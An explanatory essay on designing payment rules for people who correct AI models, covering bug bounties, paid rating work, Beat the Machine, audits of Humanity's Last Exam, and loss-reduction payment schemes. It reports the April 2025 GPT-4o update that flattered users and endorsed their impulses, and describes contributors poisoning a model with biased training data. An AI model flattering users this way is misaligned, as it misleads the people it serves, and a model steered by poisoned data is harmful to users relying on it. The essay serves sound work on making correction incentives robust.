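# Paying People to Correct an AI Without Paying Them to Manipulate It

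## How people are paid to correct an AI, and where the incentive goes wrong

Companies whose AI models answer questions in ordinary language rely on people to find many of the models' mistakes. Some of these people are professionals on contract, some are researchers seeking a reward, and many are ordinary users who press a thumbs-down button. A correction, broadly, is anything a person submits to change an AI's answers or actions, whether an error report, a label, a rating, an argument or a batch of training data. The person who submits it is a contributor, and the company that runs the AI and pays for corrections is the operator.

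Paying people to correct an AI attracts more contributors, but it also gives them a reason to submit whatever earns money, whether or not it is true. The difficulty is in the payment rule, the formula that converts a correction and its later assessment into money. A rule that rewards people for changing a model can also reward them for manipulating it.

### Four ways to change a model

The simplest way to be paid for correcting an AI is to report an error. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public "Safety Bug Bounty", through which it pays outsiders who show that its products can cause harm. OpenAI's own safety and security teams sort the reports. For one category, in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent, the behaviour has to recur in at least half of all attempts.

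The closest thing to a mass market in paid corrections is on Weibo, a Chinese social network, though it corrects people's errors rather than an AI's. Users can attach corrective notes to misleading posts, and Weibo's own reviewers approve or reject them. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2025 Weibo began paying CNY 5 to 50 (roughly $0.70 to $7) for an eligible approved note. Only the first approved note on a post earns anything, and an account can be paid for at most three notes a day.

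Labelling and rating are a much bigger business. AI companies usually buy this work through vendors. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with data delivered weekly over about six weeks. One vendor, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Doctors, lawyers and bankers can earn far more, with rates of hundreds of dollars an hour in some cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Ordinary users also rate answers, but they are unpaid and unvetted.

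A contributor can also argue for a correction to a judge, meaning the person, crowd or program that decides whether to accept it. For example, someone who thinks an assistant has a dose wrong can present the evidence. Operators seldom pay for the argument separately. They pay for it as part of the report. Weibo's contributors have to gather sources and write an explanation. OpenAI's bounty has a category for harmful actions by AI agents that the programme does not list elsewhere, and a report in that category has to indicate "plausible and material harm".

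Finally, people supply data. *An Ex-Executive of Scale AI is Taking On His Former Employer* (Palazzolo) mentions multi-million-dollar deals between developers such as OpenAI and publishers such as the Associated Press. Much other training text comes from the open web, and *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) points out that people wrote it for their own reasons. Those reasons can be commercial. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) studies suppliers who rewrite their pages to do better in AI-generated answers. In that market, whoever pays for a change wants a particular answer, and the operator may never learn who paid.

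### How a rating changes a model

Preference tuning uses people's ratings to train a model to give more answers like those rated highly and fewer like those rated badly. In Lambert's account, the standard recipe has three steps.

1. The operator trains a language model that can follow a question and answer it.
2. People compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. From their choices the operator trains a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
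3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The second step usually rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also use. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, then

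probability that a person prefers A = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

A lead of one point means people choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means they choose it 88% of the time. Training works in reverse, starting from the choices people made and looking for the scores that best explain them.

The reward model scores answers that no human has seen, so a rating can affect how it scores answers to questions the rater never read. A few hundred judgments about drug interactions can shift the scores of thousands of later answers about them. This broad effect makes ratings worth paying for, but it also makes a bad rating hard to trace. An operator can make some corrections more narrowly, for instance by fixing one wrong dose in a reference text that the assistant consults.

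AI now does part of this work. According to Lambert, models write most of the example answers used in the earlier stage of training, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and still need people to establish what the right answer is.

### What the operator can see

The operator wants a more accurate model. An operator that already had the true answers would have little need to buy corrections, so it usually pays based on what it can observe, which is whether the model changed, whether a judge agreed with the contributor, or whether several contributors agreed with one another. All of these can happen without the model becoming more accurate.

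People can approve of answers that aren't true even when nobody is cheating, as an episode at OpenAI shows. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes in combination. One was a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. These users had no money at stake. Before launch, the company's evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

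Some people misreport on purpose when money is at stake. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites findings that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lie in screening questions about their background, experience or devices to get better-paid work.

The evidence from Weibo is less worrying. Lin and colleagues compared the 90 days after the payments began with a projection from the 90 days before. Pay sharply increased the number of contributors and notes, while the quality of the notes stayed in line with the projection. This is limited reassurance, because a language model scored the notes on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and a skilful falsehood could do well on most of those. The researchers also had no access to payment records or to the history of approvals and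 rejections, and payments of a few dollars a note give people little reason to cheat.

With a stronger temptation, three abuses follow from the three things an operator can observe.

Paying people for agreement risks collusion, in which contributors coordinate with one another or with a judge to be paid without giving honest information. Ten reviewers whose pay depends on matching one another might agree to mark every answer "correct" without reading any of them. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) acknowledges this weakness in its own agreement-based scheme, under which workers who collude on uninformative answers all earn more.

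Paying contributors for a judge's approval risks encouraging strategic persuasion. A contributor might cite two small trials in favour of a treatment and leave out the large one that found no effect.

People who are paid simply for changing a model, or who have private reasons to change it, may poison it, which means supplying training data or ratings meant to teach it something false or harmful. For example, a manufacturer might submit hundreds of plausible questions and answers in which its own product is always the solution.

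### A medicine assistant at $100 a correction

Suppose a firm runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines. It invites the public to report errors and pays $100 for each correction its reviewers accept. Finding a real error takes a contributor $30 worth of effort, and the reviewers accept 90% of such reports. Inventing an error takes $1 worth of effort, and the reviewers accept 20% of those reports. The firm can also pay an expert $40 to check any submission.

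A contributor's expected profit on a submission is the chance of acceptance times the payment, minus the cost of the effort. For a real error, that is 0.9 × $100 − $30 = $60. For an invented one, it is 0.2 × $100 − $1 = $19.

| | Real error | Invented error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of effort | $30 | $1 |
| Chance of acceptance | 90% | 20% |
| Expected profit per submission | $60 | $19 |
| Submissions per hour, if an hour's effort costs $30 | 1 | 30 |
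| Expected profit per hour | $60 | $570 |
| Expected profit per accepted correction | $66.67 | $95 |

An honest submission pays three times as well as an invented one. But contributors can make many submissions, and inventing an error takes a thirtieth of the effort of finding a real one. If effort is mostly time, a contributor who values an hour at $30 can find one real error in that hour or make up thirty false ones. Inventing pays better once someone can send four inventions in the time it takes to find one real error. The 20% acceptance rate would probably fall if one account sent thirty submissions an hour, since reviewers would start to notice, but even at 3% the inventor's hour would still be worth $60.

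In an hour, one honest contributor and one inventor together produce 31 submissions. Reviewers accept an average of 6.9 of them, six of which are false. The firm pays $690 for the accepted submissions, and 87% of them make the assistant worse. Having an expert check all 31 would cost $1,240 and confirm only one real error.

A daily limit helps only if it caps submissions rather than paid corrections. With a cap like Weibo's, on three paid corrections a day, the honest contributor needs 3.3 submissions on average to reach the limit and nets $200. The inventor needs 15, at $1 each, and nets $285. With a cap of three submissions a day, accepted or not, the honest contributor nets $180 and the inventor $57, but an inventor with four accounts would net more than an honest contributor with one.

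The $30 cost of finding an error rises as the assistant improves. Suppose checking an answer costs $3 and one answer in ten is wrong, so a contributor checks ten answers on average to find an error. If the assistant improves until one answer in a hundred is wrong, finding an error costs $300. A contributor who searches honestly then loses money at a price of $100, while inventing an error still costs $1. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a related result for people who review an AI's output and are paid only for the accuracy of what they hand in. As the AI's error rate falls towards zero, the payment needed to keep these reviewers working grows without limit. With a simple reward per correct answer, it grows in proportion to one over the error rate. Cleverer formulas can slow this growth but not stop it.

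Another contributor, a company that sells a food supplement, would gain $50,000 if the assistant recommended its product. This is an outside stake, a gain from a particular answer that is unrelated to the operator's payment. Spending $1,000 on a polished, well-referenced but misleading correction makes sense for the seller if it raises the chance of a recommendation by more than two percentage points. If the operator cut its payment to zero, it would drive away everyone who invents errors for $100, but the seller would still have a reason to submit misleading corrections.

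### Four choices for whoever designs the scheme

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) criticizes companies that gather human ratings for often leaving the reasons for their design decisions partial, implicit or unstated. Those decisions include who rates, what instructions they get, and how their answers are checked and combined. Paying for corrections brings money into these decisions, and the designer has to settle what to pay for, who judges submissions, what the penalty is for a bad one, and how much influence a single contribution gets.

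The medicine firm pays for accepted corrections. It could instead pay by the hour, for agreement between contributors, or for measured improvement on test cases that contributors cannot see. Santy and colleagues doubt that money should be the main incentive under any of these rules. They cite a classic experiment in which preschool children who liked drawing were promised a reward for it. Once the reward was gone, they drew less in their free time than other children did, and the pictures they had drawn for the reward were rated slightly worse. This is weak evidence about pharmacists on contract. The concern applies more to volunteers, because they already have a motive that payment could displace.

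The judge can be a crowd, a program, or the operator's own staff, as at OpenAI and Weibo. A rule such as OpenAI's 50% threshold leaves the judge less room for opinion, so contributors gain less from being eloquent. Such a rule works for faults that anyone can reproduce by running the same attack again, but not for questions such as whether a supplement helps with joint pain.

In the running case, the problem arises because a bad submission costs its author only $1. The firm could ban repeat offenders or require a deposit that contributors lose if their correction proves bad. But *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* shows that, for suppliers competing for a place in AI answers, punishment alone can suppress manipulation but gives them no profitable way to improve. The paper's proposal therefore also rewards rewrites that bring out facts the platform can verify.

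Influence matters most when the contributor has an outside stake. Kleine Buening and colleagues study unpaid raters who want to steer the model. They prove that under one existing method of combining ratings, a single rater can in the worst case spoil the result almost completely by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. But any method that never rewards misreporting can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the benefit the group could have had, where k is the number of raters.

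## Paying for cases where the model is wrong

The simplest payment rule is a fixed reward for each case the model gets wrong. A contributor submits a question and the answer they believe is correct, and the operator pays if the model answered differently and the contributor is right. A program can check in seconds whether the answers differ, but checking whether the contributor is right requires a judge who can establish the answer without relying on the contributor or the model. This becomes harder and more expensive as models improve.

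### Beat the Machine

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) tried the rule on two programs that sorted web pages for advertisers, one detecting hate speech and the other adult content. The most damaging errors in such a system are rare. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, so if a program classifies 95% of pages correctly, someone checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Along the way, they find about 1,000 harmless pages that it flagged as hateful.

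The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to submit web addresses that the program would misclassify. Players earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page the program got wrong. To make the system harder to game, the researchers found judges elsewhere. They recruited and trained freelancers through another site, oDesk, and had student interns judge the pages for the experiments. In this first version, judging took anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, and in the meantime players couldn't tell whether they were any good at the game.

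The next version classified each page immediately and asked the player whether the result was right. A player who disputed it received provisional points, which became cash if the judges agreed. This was faster but created two new problems. Players mostly looked for harmless pages that the program had flagged as hateful, because those were much easier to find than hateful pages it had labeled harmless. Players also often cheated by submitting random addresses and disputing every classification.

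Disputing everything is a sensible strategy at these rates, because a false dispute takes the player only a click. If the judges mistakenly upheld one in twenty false disputes, a player would earn 2.5 cents on average at the full bonus for disputing a random page, compared with 0.2 cents for just submitting it.

The researchers then split the game into two tasks. One paid only for hateful pages that the program had passed as harmless, and the other only for harmless pages it had flagged. In the first task, the system could now immediately reject any page the program classified as clearly hateful, because the program hadn't missed it. Before the split, players had an incentive to call such pages harmless and hope a judge would agree. Players could still call a harmless page hateful, and refuting that still required a judge.

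Lastly, they scaled the bonus to the program's confidence. They compared the players' results under this final design with stratified sampling, a standard quality check that divides pages into bands by the program's confidence and draws the same number at random from each band. For hate speech, 27% of the players' submissions exposed an error, against 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. Attenberg and colleagues acknowledge that sampling would have found more errors if it had drawn more heavily on pages the program was unsure about. However, an operator already expects mistakes on those pages. A quarter of the errors the players found were pages that the program had passed as harmless with 100% confidence.

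The payments were low. At a 27% success rate, a hundred submissions cost at most $13.70, or about 51 cents per error. The judges also had to look at 73 pages that revealed no errors, but most people can tell fairly quickly whether a page contains hate speech.

The experiment did not establish whether the purchased errors improved the programs. The errors did follow patterns, since a new model trained on some of the errors players found could classify the rest quite well. That model did poorly on the errors found by sampling, so the players were exploring areas that the usual check missed. The researchers left open how best to use such cases, and warned that training too heavily on a model's biggest mistakes can badly damage it.

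### A larger bonus for confident mistakes

Under the final design, a player earned the full 50 cents if the program was wrong with complete confidence, and proportionally less if it was less confident. Players also earned a small bonus for a page that the program classified correctly but with only, for example, 60% confidence. This payment scale encourages players to look for the mistakes that an operator is least likely to find on its own.

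It also pays most where judges' mistakes do the most harm. Suppose the program's confidence is accurate, so it gets 99% of pages right when it is 99% confident. Suppose also that the judges misjudge 2% of pages and that players dispute everything. Out of 1,000 pages classified with 99% confidence, the program gets 10 wrong, and the judges confirm almost all of those errors. But they also uphold false disputes on about 20 of the 990 pages it got right, so two-thirds of the bonuses near the top rate go to false corrections. At 75% confidence, the same judges would confirm 245 real errors and uphold 15 false disputes, so only 6% of the bonuses would go to false corrections.

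Players who choose their pages carefully will do better than this, but the cheats in the second version did not choose carefully. An operator that pays a larger bonus when the model is more confident should therefore also check those disputes more strictly. If two judges who err independently both had to uphold a dispute at 99% confidence, the share of upheld disputes that are false would fall from two-thirds to about 4%.

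### Prizes for defeating the best models

Humanity's Last Exam offered much larger rewards for a much harder task. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the test's 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The organisers wanted a test rather than a list of corrections, but each submission, like an error report, consisted of a question, the contributor's answer, and proof that leading models answered otherwise.

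The two organisations and the test's contributors (2026) describe the prizes in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The scheme paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which may be worth more than $500 to an academic.

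Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several of the best models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. If the question had a short exact answer, all of the models had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, all but one had to. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on the questions and helped refine them, and in a second round organisers and expert reviewers chose which questions to approve.

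So the organisers checked strictly whether the models disagreed with the contributor, but much more loosely whether the contributor was right. Reviewers concentrated on whether a question met the guidelines, and they did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, as *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains. Few people can check a new result in graduate-level chemistry that quickly. After releasing the test, the organisers opened a bug bounty for mistakes in the questions.

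### How many of the answers were wrong

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human review and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions. About 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The organisers' estimates are lower. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of questions in full, and took any disputes back to the question writers until everyone agreed. This gave a disagreement rate of 15.4% across the whole public test. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse's work, gave about 18%. That figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to mark a question as disputed, so much of the gap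 between the organisers and FutureHouse comes from the rule for settling disagreements.

The organisers have a reasonable case for the more forgiving rule. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that showed the answer was right, and the others had missed it. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up. That is a problem for someone paying by the correction, because a judge who has only the literature to go on can't distinguish a true answer based on an unpublished experiment from an invented one.

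The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole test. Experts checked each question and answer, and the researchers compared the official answers with repeated attempts by several leading models. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as released. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to faulty questions, and another group of experts decided on the final versions, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the checkers lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

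These figures don't mean that three-quarters of the test was wrong, because some of the 1,143 revisions fixed only the explanation that came with a correct answer, which has no effect on a model's score. The checkers also accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, so the count of 668 sound questions is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The effect on scores is more informative. On questions where the checkers changed the question or the answer, the models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Some of this gain may be circular, since the experts could see the models' answers while deciding on repairs, but the gain is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

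On the same questions, the repairs also closed much of the gap between how confident the models were and how often they were right. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures this gap on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 63 to 28. Much of its apparent overconfidence therefore came from faulty questions and answers. A bonus that rises with the model's confidence, as in Beat the Machine, would have paid some of its highest rates for these faults.

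### Honest mistakes and gaming

Beat the Machine found people gaming the rule by disputing every classification of a string of random pages, which nobody would do honestly. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, show that many answers were wrong but not why.

A dishonest contributor could attach a wrong answer to an ordinary question. A good model would disagree with that answer, so the question would pass the automatic test and only the reviewers could stop it. Phan and colleagues evidently anticipated this. They gave reviewers instructions for dealing with suspicious submitters, and they looked harder at questions from authors whose submissions reviewers had often rejected. Contributors also had to give their names and institutions, which makes deliberate fraud riskier for an academic than for an anonymous player earning 50 cents.

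Many of the faults that Zhai and colleagues describe look like ordinary slips. In one physics answer, the author confused several related energies and got a negative value where only a positive one made sense. In a medical question, the author placed the damage that causes a paralysis of eye movement in the wrong part of the brainstem. Another author was asked how often a language model would accept text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The answer in theory is always, but the author said slightly less, because of small numerical differences between computing operations on a graphics chip. Only someone who knows a lot about the hardware would make that mistake, and any model that gave the theoretical answer would have been marked wrong.

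Mistakes like these could have made up a good part of the test without any fraud. Suppose contributors had the wrong answer in 3% of their 70,000 attempts, and the models gave a different answer every time. Then 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 16%, would have had wrong answers. The share rises because the screen removes most of the sound questions, which the models can answer, and keeps nearly all of the faulty ones.

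The reward makes this worse by discouraging contributors from rechecking their answers. When several strong models all disagree with a contributor's answer, the contributor has good reason to check it again. But under this rule the disagreement also makes the question eligible for a prize, so a contributor who finds a mistake loses the chance of winning.

### Why the share of false failures grows

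Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, and the answer key (the answer the operator treats as correct) is wrong for 50 of them. Suppose also that the model always disagrees with a wrong key. If the model correctly answers 90% of the 950 questions with correct keys, it gets 95 wrong. The operator then sees 145 apparent failures, of which 50 (34%) are the contributors' errors.

If a better model answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, it fails only 19. The 50 wrong keys are still there, and now make up 50 of 69 apparent failures, or 72%. In general, where w is the share of questions with wrong keys and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions,

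share of apparent failures due to wrong keys = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a)).

As a approaches 100%, so does this share, unless contributors make no mistakes. The table adds an even better model and the cost of having an expert check every apparent failure at $40 each, the price the medicine firm pays.

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine failures per 1,000 questions | 95 | 19 | 4.75 |
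| Wrong keys | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of apparent failures due to wrong keys | 34% | 72% | 91% |
| Cost of expert checks per genuine failure | $61 | $145 | $461 |

The effect shows up in real data. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one label each, because people have since relabelled its 50,000 test images from scratch. About 11% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of that last set were images that someone building a hard test would hope to collect, with a single object, a correct label, and no classifier naming anything in the picture.

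ImageNet also shows that models don't always disagree with a wrong key. Guo's figures imply that the older classifier disagreed with only about 63% of the wrong labels, probably because it had learned from labels with similar mistakes. If we use 63% in the example, 62% of the 98% model's failures are still false, down from 72%.

With the strong models of 2026, the share of apparent failures that aren't the model's fault can be even higher. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In three test sets drawn from published exercises and similar problems, the physicists blamed the model in only 4 of 152 cases. The other 148 were caused by a faulty question, a wrong reference answer or a mistake by the grading program. One grading program gave no credit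 for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. An operator paying $100 for each of the 152 apparent failures would have spent $15,200 to get four real ones, or $3,800 each.

The physicists also reviewed the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. After they removed faulty ones, the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. Nearly all of the rise came from shrinking the test from 202 questions to 116, since the number of correct answers barely changed, from about 96 to about 91. The review was biased in the model's favour, because the physicists looked for faults only among questions it had failed, and they could see its answers, which may have swayed them in close cases. But they would have had to be wrong very often for most of the 152 failures to be real.

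### How good the checking has to be

Suppose the medicine firm uses this rule and wants at least nine in ten of its payments to go to genuine errors. In the example with 1,000 questions, a model with 90% accuracy produces 95 genuine failures, so the judge can accept at most 10 of the 50 wrong keys and has to catch about 80% of them. With the 98% model, the judge can accept only two and has to catch 96%. With the 99.5% model, the judge can accept about one wrong key in every two batches and has to catch 99%. Each time the model's error rate halves, the judge's rate of false acceptances has to halve too. These figures assume that the judge never rejects a genuine failure. A judge who sometimes does has to catch even more of the wrong keys.

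Five minutes per question isn't enough to do this in graduate-level science. A judge who reads the contributor's answer and asks whether it seems plausible will tend to miss the same things the contributor missed. It is safer for judges to work out their own answer before seeing the contributor's or the model's, and then compare. Humanity's Last Exam had auditors solve questions in full, but only for samples of them. Its experience also supports using several experts and letting the contributor reply, because a single expert will sometimes reject a correct answer because they don't know of one obscure paper.

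Human checking after the screen can greatly reduce the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that had fooled an earlier classifier, from which people picked out the clear images of single objects. In Guo's audit, about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. ImageNet-Hard also dropped 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still have no correct label among the accepted answers. The comparison is loose because the two sets used different images and different screens. ImageNet-A's screen collects fewer wrong labels to begin with because it let the classifier choose among only 200 kinds of object.

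At present, automated checking, including by another AI, seems better suited to deciding where human experts should look than to replacing them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious answer keys. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3% of the rest. That could save experts a great deal of time. But when Guo used two AI models as judges of ImageNet-A, they found wrong labels in only 4% of the images and missed most of the errors that a human annotator had found.

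A deeper problem with letting models decide is that this payment rule rewards disagreement between strong models and the answer key, which is also one of the best signs that the key is wrong. Guo ranked the ImageNet images by how little probability the classifiers gave to the official label, a common way to find labelling errors. At the same number of images, this ranking selected almost as many wrong labels as the screen that required all 66 classifiers to fail, and 77% of the images were the same. An operator that rejects every correction strong models dispute will lose the confident model mistakes it most wants to buy, but if it pays for them all, it will also buy the contributors' mistakes. It can tell the two apart only with evidence from outside the models.

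The rule therefore works best where that evidence is easy to get. A judge can compare a disputed dose with the official prescribing information in a minute, and a program can run disputed code. In such cases a fixed reward for each verified error remains a good rule even for a very accurate model, although contributors will want more money as errors become harder to find. The operator can monitor the judges by mixing in claims whose answers it already knows. It should also withhold payment until each report has been checked, as Beat the Machine did with its provisional points, so that contributors earn nothing by submitting many junk reports that merely differ from the model's answers.

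A claim that a supplement helps with joint pain is harder to confirm, as are answers to many of the 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues left unresolved. If the operator refuses to pay for claims that no second expert can confirm, it will miss some true corrections, particularly from people with unpublished results. But paying for such claims would reward contributors for finding questions that nobody can check. The medicine firm would do better to pay people with unpublished results by the hour to set out their evidence, and to leave the assistant's answer unchanged until someone else can confirm the correction.

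## Paying for measured improvement on hidden test data

When an operator pays a fixed reward for each error, somebody has to judge every correction. The operator could instead apply the corrections, test the model, and pay for the improvement. Experts would then only need to decide the correct answers for the hidden test data, a set of cases that contributors can't see.

In 2006, Netflix released 100 million film ratings, withheld others as a test, and offered $1 million to the first team to predict the withheld ratings 10% better than a set baseline. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) point out in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* that a 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, and a 20% improvement would have earned no more than a 10% one. Competitors also had good reason to keep their methods secret. Abernethy and Frongillo instead propose having everyone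 work on one shared model and paying each contributor for the improvement they add to it.

### Profit equals the fall in loss

Loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data, so lower is better. For the medicine assistant, it could be the share of test questions that the assistant gets wrong. The operator publishes the current model, one contributor changes it, the next contributor changes the result, and so on until a closing date. The operator then reveals the test data and settles with everyone at once:

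contributor's profit = price × (loss before their update − loss after it).

Suppose the firm sets a price of $10,000 per unit of loss, or $100 per percentage point. Ana, Ben and Carla update the assistant in that order.

| | Loss before | Loss after | Profit | Pay if the firm rewards the size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.30 | 0.24 | +$600 | $600 |
| Ben | 0.24 | 0.27 | −$300 | $300 |
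| Carla | 0.27 | 0.20 | +$700 | $700 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.20 | $1,000 | $1,600 |

The profits have to add up to $1,000. Each person's "after" loss is the next person's "before" loss, so the intermediate losses cancel, leaving the starting loss minus the final loss. The firm therefore pays for exactly the improvement it gets, and it would pay only $3,000 even for a perfect assistant.

Rewarding the size of the change would cost $1,600 and pay Ben for making the assistant worse. Ben and Carla could also keep moving the loss back and forth between 0.24 and 0.27, earning $300 each time.

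A company should pay less for an improvement than the improvement is worth to it. Abernethy and Frongillo show why with a company that wants to compress data and pays a dollar for every bit it stores. If the company pays contributors the full value of each improvement, its expected total cost is the same whatever they do, because it pays them everything it saves from a better model and they reimburse it for everything it loses from a worse one. At half that price, the company keeps half of any gain and bears half of any loss.

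### Why the rule rewards honesty

The rule grew out of proper scoring rules, which are payment rules under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. Many plausible payment rules don't have this property. Suppose a pharmacist thinks there is a 70% chance that two drugs interact, and the firm pays $1 times the probability the pharmacist gave to the outcome that turns out to be true. On average, honestly reporting 70% earns 58 cents, while reporting 100% earns 70 cents.

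The quadratic scoring rule corrects this. It pays twice the probability given to the true outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities (*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, 2020). The honest pharmacist still earns 58 cents on average, but claiming certainty now earns only 40 cents, and answering 50% earns 50 cents.

Abernethy and Frongillo replace the forecast with a whole model and the score with the model's loss. A contributor can't affect the loss before their own update, so they can raise their expected profit only by lowering the expected loss after it. Someone who knew how often each kind of question and answer comes up (the true distribution) would therefore earn the most by moving the model to the version with the lowest expected loss, however good or bad the model was before. Someone less sure does best by moving the model to the version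 they think is best, and loses money if they are wrong.

This argument assumes that contributors care only about their average profit, update the model once, and have no outside stake. It also takes the operator's loss function as given, and a bad choice can make the payments unreasonable. Suppose a pharmacist finds a wrong dose that affects one question in 10,000. Fixing it lowers the true loss by 0.0001, which is worth $1. On a test of 1,000 questions, the pharmacist has about a 10% chance of earning $10 and otherwise earns nothing. That doesn't justify $30 worth of effort, even if the wrong dose could kill someone. The firm can give dangerous questions more weight in the loss, but a fixed reward is simpler for single errors. Payment by loss reduction suits people with a lot of data. *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, 2015) extends the idea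 to people who have data points to sell, while keeping the operator's budget bounded.

### Damaging the model and repairing it

The rule works only if the firm collects Ben's $300. If it pays the winners and forgives what the losers owe, it spends $1,300 on an improvement priced at $1,000, and two partners can make money without improving anything. One submits bad data that raises the model's loss from 0.20 to 0.40 and pays nothing. The other undoes the damage and collects $2,000, and they can do it again the next day. If the firm collects what the losers owe, the first partner pays the same $2,000 that the second receives, so the pair gain nothing.

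Abernethy and Frongillo require each contributor to deposit enough to cover the most they could lose, because an anonymous contributor is unlikely to pay an invoice. A smaller deposit would make the partners' scheme less profitable but wouldn't stop it. If the firm asked for $500, the partners would still make $1,500 each time.

Deposits also stop people from submitting junk in the hope of getting lucky. Suppose an update corrects 2% of the assistant's answers by chance and spoils another 2%. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would typically show a gain or loss worth about $63. These average out to zero if the firm charges for losses as well as paying for gains, but if it pays only for gains, each worthless update earns about $25 on average.

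Full deposits are expensive, though. An assistant with a loss of 0.20 could in principle get everything wrong after a bad update, so even someone who expects to earn $100 would have to deposit $8,000. For a simple statistical model, Abernethy and Frongillo can set the deposit in proportion to how far an update moves the model, because a small move can do only limited damage. It's hard to see an equally tight limit for a language model, because a modest batch of examples can affect a wide range of answers.

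They suggest that the operator give the first few participants vouchers to cover the deposit, so that people who can't or won't risk their own money can take part. The operator would need to know who was getting the vouchers, because a person with two accounts could use a voucher to damage the model and their own money to repair it, which would bring back the original scheme. Without vouchers, fake accounts are much less of a problem, because lowering the loss from 0.30 to 0.20 earns $1,000 in total whether one account does it or ten.

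An operator that controls its own model could also test each update on arrival and discard the harmful ones, leaving nothing to repair. But contributors would learn something about the hidden test from every acceptance or rejection, and with no penalty for failure, they could keep submitting variations until one passed.

### When contributors don't trust the operator

All of this requires contributors to trust the firm to test the model honestly. *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris and Waggoner, 2019) describes a version for cases where nobody trusts the provider of the test data. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain where neither side can alter it, holds the money and calculates the payments.

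1. The provider hands over a bounty and divides the test data into 100 equal parts. It publishes a hash of each part, a short code computed from the data. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but if the provider later changes even one answer, the hash will no longer match.
2. The program picks 10 of the 100 parts at random, and the provider has to reveal them. If they don't match their hashes, the process stops and the provider loses the bounty.
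3. Each contributor puts down a deposit of one unit of currency and submits data, and the program updates the model.
4. At the end, the provider reveals the other 90 parts. The program checks them against their hashes and works out what each contributor has won or lost.

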